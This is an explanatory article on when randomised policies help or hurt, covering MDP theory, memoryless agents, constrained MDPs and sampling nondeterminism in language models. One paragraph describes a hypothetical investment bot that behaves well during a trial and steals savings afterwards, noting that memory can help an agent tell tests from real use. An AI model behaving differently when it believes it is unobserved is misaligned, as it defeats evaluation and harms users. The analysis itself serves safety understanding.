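# When randomised policies make AI systems safer, and when they make them less safe

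## Policies, randomness, and why a fixed choice is usually enough

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, a policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in every situation it might face. The agent can be a person, a chess program or a language model that books flights. Under a deterministic policy, the agent always takes the same action in the same situation. Under a stochastic policy, also called a randomised policy, the agent draws its action from a probability distribution. For example, it might go left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time.

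Most language models in use act partly at random, and AI safety researchers have also proposed randomising on purpose, for instance to make an inspector's visits hard to predict. Whether randomness helps depends on who randomises (the agent or its overseers), who cannot predict the result, and whether anyone can reproduce the draw afterwards, which matters especially to anyone investigating an accident. The standard mathematical starting point, however, is that under ordinary conditions some fixed choice does at least as well as any randomised one.

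### A commuter with a bicycle

Suppose a commuter's bicycle is in one of two states each morning, good or faulty. When it is good, she rides it. When it is faulty, she has two possible actions. She can ride it anyway, or leave it at a repair shop and walk. A ride on a good bicycle earns her 10 points of reward, a ride on a faulty one 4, and a walk nothing. A good bicycle has a 0.2 chance of being faulty the morning after a ride. A faulty bicycle stays faulty until she takes it to the shop, which returns it in good order a day later.

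This is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. How the bicycle came to be faulty makes no difference to tomorrow. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook draft, specify an MDP by its states, its actions, the probabilities of moving between states, the rewards, a starting distribution, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discount factor shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value. The value of a policy is then its expected discounted reward:

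V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The expectation E averages over randomness in the world and any randomness in the policy. With γ = 0.9 and a faulty bicycle on the first morning, "always ride" has a value of 40 and "always repair" a value of about 76.3.

### Why a coin cannot beat the better option

*Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) gives an example of a single choice. A driver at a stop sign wants to drive straight through an empty intersection, but worries that a patrol officer is hidden nearby. If the chance of an officer is 0.1, the fine is 20 units and stopping costs 1.1 units, then driving through costs 2 units on average. Flipping a fair coin to decide costs 1.55 on average. Biasing the coin changes that average, but cannot bring it below the 1.1 she would pay by stopping.

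If an agent takes action aᵢ with probability δᵢ, its expected utility is the sum of δᵢ·U(aᵢ), where U(aᵢ) is the expected utility of taking aᵢ for certain. This sum is a weighted average of the U(aᵢ), so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If the actions tie, randomising makes no difference. Icard makes the more general point that randomising cannot help under any convex value function, meaning one on which a mixture is never worth more than the weighted average of its parts. Anyone who recommends randomising therefore has to identify something that makes a mixture worth more than that average.

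A fixed choice in each state is still enough when today's action changes tomorrow's options. For every MDP with finitely many states and actions and discounted reward, some deterministic policy that does not change over time is optimal from every starting state. Agarwal and colleagues prove that no other policy does better, including those that randomise or use the whole history.

Their proof reduces the sequence to single choices. The best the commuter can expect from Tuesday onwards depends only on Tuesday's state, however she reached it. So on Monday each action has a single score, which is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected best value of the next state. With a faulty bicycle, repairing scores 0 + 0.9 × 84.7, or about 76.3, where 84.7 is the best value from a good morning. Riding once and then behaving optimally scores 4 + 0.9 × 76.3, or about 72.6. Flipping a coin to choose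 between them scores an average of the two, which can't beat repairing, just as at the stop sign. The same reasoning holds every later morning, so a rule that picks a top-scoring action in each state is optimal, and ties can go either way.

One practical benefit is that the search for an optimal policy can be limited to a finite set. With ten states and three actions in each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 deterministic policies but a continuum of stochastic ones.

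### The corners of the set of policies

The theorem also has a geometric interpretation, which makes the exceptions easier to understand. Under a given policy, the agent spends some share of its discounted time in each state taking each action. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the common name for the list of these shares, the occupancy measure. The policy's value is the sum of each share times its reward, divided by 1 − γ, so value is a linear function of the shares.

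The commuter's choices determine three shares: riding a good bicycle, riding a faulty one, and repairing. "Always ride" gives (0, 1, 0), since she starts with a faulty bicycle and never fixes it. "Always repair" gives roughly (0.763, 0, 0.237). If she flips a fair coin on every faulty morning, the shares are about (0.616, 0.192, 0.192). This point is on the straight line between the other two, about 81% of the way from "always ride" to "always repair". Value rises steadily along the line, from 40 for "always ride" to 76.3 for "always repair", and is 69.3 for the coin flip.

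With more states, the line becomes a polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners, usually in many dimensions. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, though a whole edge or face may tie with it. In *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015) use this fact to prove that some deterministic policy maximises long-run average reward, by showing that every corner comes from a deterministic policy.

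*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a short proof that the corners are exactly the deterministic policies. Suppose a deterministic policy's shares were an average of the shares of two other policies. Shares are never negative, so both of those policies would have to give zero share to every action that the deterministic policy leaves out. They would then act just as it does in every state they reach, so all three would be the same point. A deterministic policy is therefore always a corner. Conversely, every corner is the only best point for some choice of rewards. Some deterministic policy is also optimal for those rewards, so it must be that corner.

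Value follows a straight line in the shares, but not in the probabilities that define the policy. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) shows that value is a ratio of two polynomials in those probabilities. This is why a fifty-fifty coin takes the commuter 81% of the way to the better policy rather than half. Small changes to an agent's action probabilities can have large effects on where it spends its time, or hardly any.

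### What has to fail before chance can help

The theorem rests on assumptions, and each serious argument for randomised policies applies when one of them fails. The agent must see the state, or remember enough to work it out. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan show in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* that when two states look alike to an agent without memory, the best stochastic policy can beat the best deterministic one by an arbitrarily large margin. There must be no side constraint, such as a cap on average harm, because a cap cuts through the polytope, and the best permitted point may then lie partway along an edge, as a mixture of deterministic policies. The agent must have a model of the world that it trusts, because an agent that plans for the least favourable of several models is no longer maximising an average, and mixing can then work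 as a hedge. The environment must not respond to the policy. Icard notes that against a rock-paper-scissors opponent who learns your policy before choosing, you would want to play all three moves with equal probability. Finally, the reward must measure what the designers want, because the top-scoring action under a faulty measure may be the one that exploits the fault. This is the argument for a quantilizer, an agent that draws at random from the better-scoring actions instead of taking the top-scoring one.

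Icard adds that someone who has run out of time to think should flip a coin if that is the best idea they have had so far. In his example, a penalty kicker can flip a coin to guarantee an even chance of choosing the side the goalkeeper leaves open, and may not have time to find a better method. This is consistent with the averaging argument, which requires probabilities that the kicker has not had time to form.

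### Randomness that nobody chose

Deliberate randomisation means that someone sets the probabilities of different actions because they expect the variation itself to help. AI systems' actions also vary for other reasons, and the arguments for deliberate randomisation do not automatically apply to that variation.

Exploration is one reason to randomise. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions that look second-best to find out whether they are better than they look. Icard compares this to ordering at a restaurant, because a new dish may be worth the risk of a disappointing meal if you will come back many times, but is hardly worth it on your last visit. Adding noise to the choice is an easy way to get this variety. But the noise is there to help the agent learn, and the policy it ends up with can be deterministic.

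Language models introduce chance at a different point. The model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), the software converts the scores into probabilities, and a decoder draws one token. The temperature setting controls how evenly the probabilities are spread. At temperature zero, the decoder takes the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. In an agent that uses tools, these draws can change the agent's actions as well as its wording. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives the same message twice and checks the account on one run but recommends escalation to a human on another. Such an agent has a stochastic policy over actions, but its probabilities are a by-product of training and a temperature setting, and nobody chose them to fool an opponent or keep harm below a limit.

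Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all variation from a model's answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and *LLM-42* (2026) traces how the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can swap their ranking, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) stresses that this variation comes from arithmetic, not from random sampling. According to *DiFR* (2025), routines that always add in the same order can eliminate much of it on fixed hardware, but real services often mix chip types and software versions. The variation is a poor source of useful unpredictability because its odds depend on how busy the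 server is.

An agent with a fixed policy can also look random. If a web page changes or a database times out, the same policy can lead to a different action because the situation is different.

### One draw or many, and who can repeat them

The commuter could flip her coin once, on the first morning, and commit for good to "always ride" or "always repair", or she could flip it afresh on every faulty morning. The single flip is worth the average of 40 and 76.3, about 58.1, because half the time she rides a faulty bicycle for ever. Fresh flips are worth 69.3, because she eventually takes the bicycle to the shop. A neighbour who knows her method can predict everything from the first faulty morning on if she flips only once, but has even odds of guessing her choice each faulty morning if she flips afresh.

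Now suppose she makes all her flips in advance and writes the results on a list. The probabilities are the same as with fresh flips, but she is following a deterministic plan that she drew at random from a very large set of plans. Game theorists call this equivalence Kuhn's theorem. Icard uses it to extend the averaging argument to computer programs, showing that if the set of possible inputs is finite and using more computation carries no penalty, a randomised program performs no better than the best deterministic program in the equivalent random draw. Following the list requires her to remember her place in it, so the equivalence fails for agents with too little memory to do that.

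It also matters where the draws come from. Private randomness comes from a source that only the agent can see and nobody can consult again, such as unrecorded electrical noise. Seeded randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, which calculates a long series of random-looking numbers from a starting number, the seed. If the seed is secret and the generator is strong, outsiders cannot predict the draws, but anyone who holds the seed can compute them again. Hydari and Iqbal make the same point about language models, noting that the decoder samples, but the generator's state, the model, its input, the decoding procedure and the arithmetic together determine the output.

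So whether a policy is random depends partly on what the observer knows. To someone who holds the seed, a seeded agent is deterministic, with the seed as an extra input. This helps oversight because an auditor with the seed can recompute the agent's random draws and check whether a bad action resulted from chance, which is impossible if the agent's randomness is private. The seed reproduces only the draws, though, and not outside conditions such as the content of a web page or the load on a commercial server.

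### Small chances over many draws

A stochastic policy that gives a small probability to a bad action will produce that action eventually, if the agent draws often enough. Let p be the probability on each draw and let the draws be independent. The agent avoids the action n times running with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that it takes the action at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.001, the chance of at least one bad action is about 63% over 1,000 draws and above 99% over 5,000. The expected number of bad actions in 1,000 draws is one, but about 37% of such runs contain none, and others contain two or more. The same 63% applies to an example in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), in which a model answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm.

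Real queries vary in risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives each query its own probability of producing a given behaviour. If the draws are independent, the probability that at least one of n queries produces it is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). A few queries with large probabilities can account for most of this overall probability.

Under a deterministic policy, the probability of a harmful answer in any one situation is either 0 or 1, so repeating the situation tells you nothing new. A single fixed answer can therefore be a poor guide to a model that will run with sampling switched on. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small models with safety training. Under greedy decoding, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they drew 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. An automatic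 judge marked the answers, and its mistakes also add up over repeated draws. If a model always refused, a judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would still flag about 63% of the requests at least once. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B, another of the models, so false alarms alone probably do not explain Llama's figure.

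## Acting without memory when different situations look the same

The theorem that some deterministic policy is always optimal assumes that the agent can see which state it is in. Suppose instead that the commuter's bicycle has a hidden fault that wears out the frame without changing how the bicycle looks or rides. This is an example of partial observability, where the agent receives only a signal of the state, called an observation, and different states can produce the same observation. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is an MDP that also specifies the probability of each observation in each state.

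Memory can make up for part of what the agent cannot see. The commuter could count the days since her last visit to the shop and work out how likely a fault is. In general, the optimal policy in a POMDP depends on the whole history of observations and actions, or equivalently on the belief state, which is the probability of each state given that history. But such policies are hard to find. Müller and Montúfar note that planning with unlimited memory over an infinite horizon is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Engineers therefore sometimes settle for a memoryless policy, which depends only on what the agent observes now. It needs little storage and computation, but it has to treat all situations that look alike in the same way. Choosing actions at random can help with this limitation.

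### Two states that look alike

Singh and colleagues use a world with two identical-looking states and two actions, A and B. A is the right action in one state and B in the other. The right action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, so the right action changes after every success. The wrong action gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is.

Let R = 1 and γ = 0.9, and let the agent start where A is right. If it always takes A, it earns 1, moves to the state where A is wrong, and loses 1 at every step from then on. Its return is

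R − γR/(1 − γ) = 1 − 9 = −8

An agent that always takes B does even worse, at −10. If the agent flips a fair coin at every step, it is right half the time in every state, so its expected return is 0.

| Policy | What the agent needs | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | Nothing | −8 |
| Fair coin at every step | A source of chance | 0 |
| Alternate A and B | Memory of its last action | 10, or 8 if it begins with B |
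| Right action in each state | Sight of the state | 10 |

All these returns grow in proportion to R, so the advantage of alternating over the fair coin has no upper limit, and neither does the coin's advantage over the fixed action. (If the agent knows that it starts where A is right, it can gain about 0.03 over the fair coin by taking A with probability 0.53.) Singh and colleagues recommend searching among stochastic memoryless policies, which excludes alternation because it requires memory, though only of a single action.

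The coin works because a mistake wastes only one step and the agent can then try again, whereas an agent with a fixed action is stuck. Montúfar and colleagues give a more natural example, a maze in which the agent senses only the walls around it. Two cells look the same to the agent. If it always goes the same way from them, it walks in circles and never reaches the reward, so the agent should sometimes go east and sometimes west.

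The benefit of randomising shrinks as more states look alike. In another of their examples, the agent faces n identical-looking states and has n actions. The right action for the current state gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to a random state, while any other action gives a reward of −1 and leaves it in place. An agent that always takes the same action soon gets stuck and loses 1 per step. Choosing uniformly at random is the best memoryless policy, but with ten states it still loses 0.8 per step on average.

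### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a one-person problem that shows most clearly why the averaging argument does not apply here. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he drives past both, he reaches a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed another.

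If he plans always to exit, he gets 0, and if he plans always to drive on, he gets 1. No fixed plan takes him home, because that requires driving on at one exit and turning off at the next. Now suppose that he drives on with probability p at each exit. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

A fair coin gives 1.25. The best value of p is 2/3, which gives 4/3. If he could remember, he would get 4.

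The averaging argument still applies if the driver flips a coin once, in the bar, to choose between "always exit" and "always drive on", so his expected payoff can't exceed 1. If he flips at each exit instead, he can combine the two plans within one journey, driving on once and then turning off. Because the same probability p applies at both exits, the expected payoff includes a p² term, and it peaks at a value of p between the two fixed plans.

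Piccione and Rubinstein call this condition absentmindedness: the agent can meet the same decision point twice on one path without knowing it. Following John Isbell's 1957 work, they prove that without absentmindedness, some fixed plan always does at least as well as any randomised one. They also show that for any decision problem with absentmindedness, there are payoffs that make randomising strictly better. *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (2016) extends the first result to games, where a forgetful player who is not absent-minded has a deterministic best reply to any given strategy of the opponent.

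Forgetting alone does not make randomising useful. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) describes a player, Dory, who sees one of n equally likely symbols and must name it twice, but forgets it after the first time. Her second answer is right with probability 1/n whether she guesses at random or always names the same symbol. Randomising does help another player, Lenny, who must choose left n/2 times in a row and then right n/2 times. His memory resets after every move, so he cannot tell which move he is on, and any fixed action is certain to fail. Flipping a fair coin for each move succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a thousand for ten moves. That is the best he can do, though he would succeed every time if he could remember his moves.

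In the original problem, the commuter could see the fault. Her coin also applied the same probability on many mornings, yet her best policy was a fixed one. The difference depends on how many states can produce the same observation. A policy's value is a ratio of polynomials, and Müller and Montúfar show that its degree in the action probabilities at one observation is at most the number of states that can produce that observation. With only one such state, the degree is at most one, so the ratio has no peak between its endpoints. When two states share an observation, squares can appear, as they do for the driver, and the best probability may lie between 0 and 1.

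Researchers also disagree about what the driver should think once he reaches an exit. If he planned to drive on with probability 2/3, then he is at the first exit with probability 0.6, since he reaches the second only two times in three. Piccione and Rubinstein calculate that, given this belief, he would now prefer to drive on with probability only 1/3, although he has learned nothing unexpected. They regard this as a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ but are not inconsistent. For an AI system whose designers set its probabilities in advance, the calculation in the bar is the relevant one. A driver who adopted 1/3 as his policy at both exits would get only 1 on average, no better than always driving on.

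### How much randomness an agent needs

Montúfar and colleagues prove that, even when randomising helps, an agent never needs to randomise at an observation that identifies the state. If u observations are ambiguous and there are a actions, some optimal memoryless policy is a mixture of at most u(a − 1) + 1 deterministic policies. For some problems, no smaller number is enough. Their maze has two ambiguous observations and four actions, so randomising needs at most six degrees of freedom, compared with 30 for the full set of memoryless policies.

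Müller and Montúfar credit Montúfar and Rauh (2017) with a further bound, which is that at each observation the agent needs no more actions than there are states that could have produced that observation. If two states look alike, two actions are enough even if a hundred are available. These need not be the actions that would be best if the agent could see the state, because a safer action may do better when the agent is unsure which state it is in.

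These results matter for testing as well as efficiency. If designers know which observations are ambiguous, they can make the agent randomise only in response to those and behave predictably everywhere else. Missing information does not justify randomising in every situation.

### Learning when to randomise

In the driver's problem, the probabilities are already worked out, but an agent usually has to learn them. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, tested a method that slightly raises the probability of any action that has earned more than average after a given observation. During learning, it keeps every action's probability at 0.02 or more so that the agent keeps exploring. They tried it on four problems and published single runs, which they checked were typical. In the two-state world, the agent's chance of taking A started at 10% and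 ended close to 50%. The agent also came close to the best mixture in a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors, where it needs to randomise because its opponent learns.

The other two problems are closer to practical tasks. One is a grid of 11 cells where the agent senses only walls to its east and west, and whether it has reached the goal or a penalty cell. Each move has a one-in-five chance of going in the wrong direction. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, loses 1 for entering the penalty cell, and loses 0.04 for every other move. Over a million test steps, the learned randomised policy earned 0.047 per step, about twice the 0.024 earned by the best deterministic memoryless policy. An earlier method that used memory earned 0.12, five times as much as the deterministic policy.

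In the remaining problem, a dispatcher sends jobs of three types to three servers. Each server is fastest at one type and takes 50% longer on the others, and all servers slow down as their queues fill. The dispatcher sees the type of the next job but not the queues. The best fixed rule sends every job to the server that is fastest at its type. It places 87% of jobs, and the rest are dropped because a server is full. The learned policy places 95%.

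The learned probabilities suggest why. Half of all jobs are of the first type, which overloads the server that specialises in them. Only a sixth are of the third type, so the third server had room to spare, and the dispatcher sent it about a quarter of the first-type jobs. A dispatcher that could count might get the same benefit without randomising, by sending every fourth first-type job to the third server.

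### A clock can replace the coin

It is less clear how often stochastic memoryless policies beat deterministic ones in practice. In *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs*, Cohen and Parmentier (2022) computed optimal memoryless policies for a wide range of standard test problems and found that they performed reasonably well, although the field generally considered such policies useless. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025) report in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* that these policies came within 20% of the value of the best policy with full memory on 60% of the problems. In their view, these results cast doubt on the general claim that stochastic memoryless policies outperform deterministic ones. They also cite a proof by Yu and Bertsekas (2008) that deterministic policies with a finite memory can come as close as you like to the best deterministic policy.

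Van Zuijlen and Antunes developed a fast way to find good deterministic policies. It improves the policy for one time step, recalculates only what that change affects, then moves to the neighbouring step, sweeping forwards and backwards through the task. They tested it on randomly generated problems against several other methods, including a gradient method that allowed randomised policies. In a problem with 200 states, 50 observations and 50 actions, the new method and the gradient method reached the same value, but the new method took 0.7 seconds and the gradient method took 516. In tests on nine smaller problem sizes, no other method found a better policy.

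The policies in these tests could change from one time step to the next, so the tests do not show that chance is useless to a memoryless agent. An agent needs a clock to follow such a policy, and a clock is a form of memory. Each combination of time and observation comes up at most once in a run, so the agent is never absent-minded. Isbell's result then guarantees that some deterministic policy is as good as any random one, however little else the agent remembers. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) proves the corresponding result for tasks that never end.

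They also give an example in which knowing the time helps an agent a great deal, while randomising barely helps. The agent moves along an endless row of cells of two colours. In each cell, one action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, and the other gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. The right action depends on the cell's number, which the agent can work out from the time but not from the colour. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best fixed memoryless policy has a value of about 4, because the agent makes a mistake every time it reaches the third cell. Following a timetable has a value of 10. A numerical search of randomised memoryless policies found none appreciably better than the fixed one.

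The commuter's hidden fault is a less extreme case. Suppose her bicycle is faulty on the first morning, and an unnecessary visit to the shop means losing only that day's ride. Riding every day is still worth 40. If she takes the bicycle to the shop at random on about one morning in five, the value rises to 52.4. Going every fifth morning, starting with the first, is worth 64.7, because she avoids both needless repeat visits and long gaps between visits. If she could see the fault, she would get 76.3. The fixed schedule therefore achieves about two thirds of the possible improvement over riding every day, and random visits achieve about one third.

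Randomness and memory can also replace each other when an agent sees everything but its goal depends on its past. In a game in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a player has to keep returning to two places for ever. A fixed rule without memory always picks the same place, so it fails, but a player who picks each with positive probability succeeds with probability one. For harder goals, randomness can replace only some of the memory. *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games* (2026) describes a case where randomising cuts the memory required from doubly exponential to linear.

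An agent that acts alone and plays optimally never does worse with more memory, since it can ignore what it remembers, but an agent that deals with others can. Berker and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to trust an investment bot that begins with a free trial. If the bot cannot tell whether the trial is over, it behaves well throughout, because cheating might get it caught before it has any money to take. If it can remember, it will behave well during the trial and then steal her savings. Alice foresees this and declines to use the bot, which leaves them both worse off. Anyone who gives an AI agent more memory to improve its performance may therefore also be helping it tell a test from real use. Some training methods withhold memory for a different purpose, to make an agent choose at random.

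### When a mistake cannot be undone

In the maze and the two-state world, a wrong action only delays the agent, but the driver can end up in the disastrous area. Under his best random policy, this happens on an average of three nights in nine, while he gets home on two and sleeps at the motel on four. Over ten nights, he has a 98% chance of at least one disaster. Always driving on has a lower average payoff but never leads to disaster.

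Whether the driver should randomise depends on how bad the first exit is. Suppose its payoff is −d, instead of 0 as in the original story. His best probability of driving on is then (4 + d)/6, which reaches 1 when d = 2, half the reward for getting home. If d is 2 or more, he should never take an exit, so the best policy without memory is again a fixed one. But he has to know d to work this out, and if he estimates it at less than 2 when it is really 2 or more, he will randomise when he should not.

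Van Zuijlen and Antunes prefer deterministic policies where predictability and safety are essential, and the case for them is stronger when errors are irreversible. A cleaning robot that keeps returning to the same corner can reasonably randomise its moves to escape the loop. But an agent that can't tell a test database from a live one should not decide at random whether to delete it, and needs a record of which database it opened.

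If no such record exists, a cautious third action can still be better than guessing. Montúfar and colleagues describe two states that look alike, where each of two actions is very good in one state and very bad in the other. A third action has a moderate penalty in both and leads to a state where every action has a high reward. If a right guess gained 10 points and a wrong one lost 100, guessing with a fair coin would lose 45 on average, so the third action would be better even if its penalty were fairly large.

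For an AI agent, the third action could be a request for help. Suppose that at each exit the driver can phone someone who will tell him which exit it is, and that each call reduces his payoff by c. He calls twice and gets home, for a payoff of 4 − 2c. In the original problem, this beats the best coin whenever c is less than 4/3. If the first exit is bad enough that he would otherwise always drive on, calling is better whenever c is less than 1.5. The policy "always call, then follow the answer" is deterministic and requires no memory.

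## Limits on average harm

An agent that sees and remembers everything can still gain from chance if its designers cap the harm it may do on average. Suppose it has two actions. Action A earns 10 points and has a 10% chance of causing harm. Action B earns 4 points and is harmless. The designers want as many points as possible, with a chance of harm of at most 2%. Always taking A breaks the cap, so the best permitted fixed choice is B, which earns 4. If the agent instead takes A one time in five, at random, the chance of harm is 0.2 × 10% = 2%, and its average earnings are

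0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2

A mixture still cannot beat the better of its two actions, but here the cap forbids the better action and permits the mixture.

If the choice comes up repeatedly and the cap applies to the long-run average, an agent that can count gets the same result without randomising by taking A every fifth time. It needs to randomise if it cannot count, or if the risk of each choice, assessed beforehand, must be no more than 2%.

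### The constrained problem as a linear programme

A constrained MDP adds one or more costs to an MDP, with a limit on the expected total of each. A cost can be anything the designers want to keep low, such as injuries, fuel or money. With one cost, the task is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward among those whose expected discounted cost is at most the limit d.

This is easiest to solve in terms of the shares of discounted time that the agent spends in each state taking each action. Let x(s, a) be the share for state s and action a, with reward r(s, a) and cost c(s, a). Let μ(s) be the probability of starting in s, and P(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The task is to maximise

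Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to three conditions:

- Σₐ x(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a), for every state s′
- Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) d
- x(s, a) ≥ 0

The first condition makes the time spent in each state match how often the agent arrives there, and the second is the cap. The objective and both conditions are linear in the unknown shares, so standard software can solve the problem efficiently as a linear programme. Dividing each share by the total for its state gives the policy's action probabilities. *Discounted Continuous-Time Constrained Markov Decision Processes in Polish Spaces* (Guo and Song, 2011) extends the method to agents that act in continuous time.

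For the commuter with the visibly faulty bicycle, "always repair" has an expected discounted total of 2.37 visits to the shop. If she is limited to half of that, the best permitted shares are halfway between those of "always ride" and "always repair", and their value is 58.1. She spends 0.5 of her discounted time riding a faulty bicycle and 0.119 having it repaired, so on each morning the bicycle is faulty she should go to the shop with probability 0.119/0.619, or about 19%. Flipping a fair coin once, on the first morning, to choose between the two fixed policies would give the same averages, but she would then either never visit the shop or have an expected discounted total of twice the limit.

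### One cap needs one coin

The possible shares form a polytope whose corners are the deterministic policies. A cap on average harm makes a flat cut through this polytope, removing the corners that exceed the cap and creating new ones where the cut crosses the edges. Each edge joins two deterministic policies, so each new corner is a mixture of two. The best permitted point is again at a corner. If the best policy without the cap already satisfies it, that policy remains the best and the agent has no reason to randomise.

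Some optimal policy randomises at most once per cap. At a corner of the linear programme, there are at most as many non-zero shares as equations. The programme has one equation for each state the agent visits and at most one for each cap. Every visited state needs at least one non-zero share, for the action taken there, so m caps leave at most m non-zero shares for extra actions. In a system with a thousand states and one cap, designers can therefore confine the randomness to a choice between two actions in a single state.

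Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, prove a related result for problems with a continuum of states. Under certain continuity conditions, some optimal policy mixes at most m + 1 deterministic policies. The weights can vary from state to state, so the agent may have to randomise in many states, but always among the same policies.

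Designers could penalise the agent for harm instead of setting a cap. With a penalty of 60 points per harm, action A is worth 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 4, the same as B. The agent always takes A if the penalty is smaller and always takes B if it is larger. At exactly 60 it is indifferent, so no penalty gives it a reason to choose A one time in five. Designers can still use the figure of 60 to work out that each extra percentage point of permitted harm is worth 0.6 points.

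### What an average cap permits

The 2% is the risk before the draw. Once the draw has selected A, the chance of harm is 10%, and the agent takes A even though it has a harmless alternative. If each choice affects a different person, about one person in five faces a 10% risk and the others face none. The cap also doesn't stop rare harms from accumulating over many choices.

The mixture has no safety margin either. If the designers underestimated A's risk and it is really 15%, the mixture causes harm 3% of the time and exceeds the cap. The mistake does not affect an agent that always takes B.

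In some settings, an average is the right thing to limit. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes for Response-Adaptive Procedures in Clinical Trials* (Baas, Braaksma and Boucherie, 2024) considers trials that send more patients to whichever of two treatments is doing better, to treat as many patients successfully as possible. One constraint limits the chance of declaring a difference between equally good treatments, and another sets a minimum chance of detecting a real difference. Both chances are by definition averages over imagined repetitions of the trial. Baas and colleagues prefer constraints to penalties because they know in advance that a constraint will shrink the set of permitted policies.

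### Limits on every episode and at every moment

Designers who find a limit on average harm too permissive can choose a stricter kind of limit. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) discusses several.

| Limit | What has to stay within bounds | Can mixing help? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | The average total cost over all episodes | Yes |
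| Chance constraint | The probability that an episode's total exceeds the budget | Yes |
| Almost-sure constraint | The total in every episode that could occur | No |
| Anytime constraint | The running total at every step of every possible episode | No |

Mixing helps with a chance constraint because a probability is an average in which each episode over budget counts as 1 and every other episode as 0. The cap on A and B is a chance constraint. Under an almost-sure or anytime constraint, a mixture is permitted only if every policy it might select is permitted. By the averaging argument, the best permitted policy then does at least as well as any permitted mixture, though that policy may need to track how much of the budget has been used.

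The almost-sure and anytime constraints differ when costs can be negative. If a car refuels on the way, its net fuel use over the whole journey might be within budget even though it would run out of fuel halfway. Only the anytime constraint forbids this.

These stricter limits can leave an agent with very little to do. If every useful action has some small chance of harm, a ban on harm in every possible episode rules out all useful actions.

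### Checking the limit again at every step

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) proposes a limit between these extremes. In the paper's example, a rover must drive through one of two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks cause 10 units of wheel damage. The limit on expected damage is 5. The rover has a rock sensor that is correct 80% of the time. If the sensor indicates rocks, the expected damage in tunnel A is 8, and otherwise it is 2. These average 5, so a rover that ignores the sensor and always drives through A satisfies the limit.

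Under the optimal policy in the simplified version that Ho and colleagues analyse, the rover drives half the time into a tunnel where it expects 8 units of damage, although it could still take the other tunnel and stay within the limit. They call this "stochastic self-destruction". The policy is deterministic, so a ban on randomising would not prevent it. It happens because the limit applies only to the damage expected at the start, so low damage in some runs can offset high damage in others.

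Their remedy is to apply the limit again after every action and observation. At each point, the expected cost so far plus the expected cost still to come must be within the original limit. The rover then has to avoid tunnel A when its sensor indicates rocks. It may still be damaged if the sensor is wrong, whereas a ban on damage in every possible episode would not allow this.

If any policy satisfies this recursive limit, some deterministic policy is optimal, because the limit applies again after each random draw. If the agent might draw either of two actions, each must satisfy the limit on its own, so the agent can take the better one. In the opening example, the expected harm after drawing A is 10%, which exceeds the 2% cap, so the agent must always take B and earn 4.

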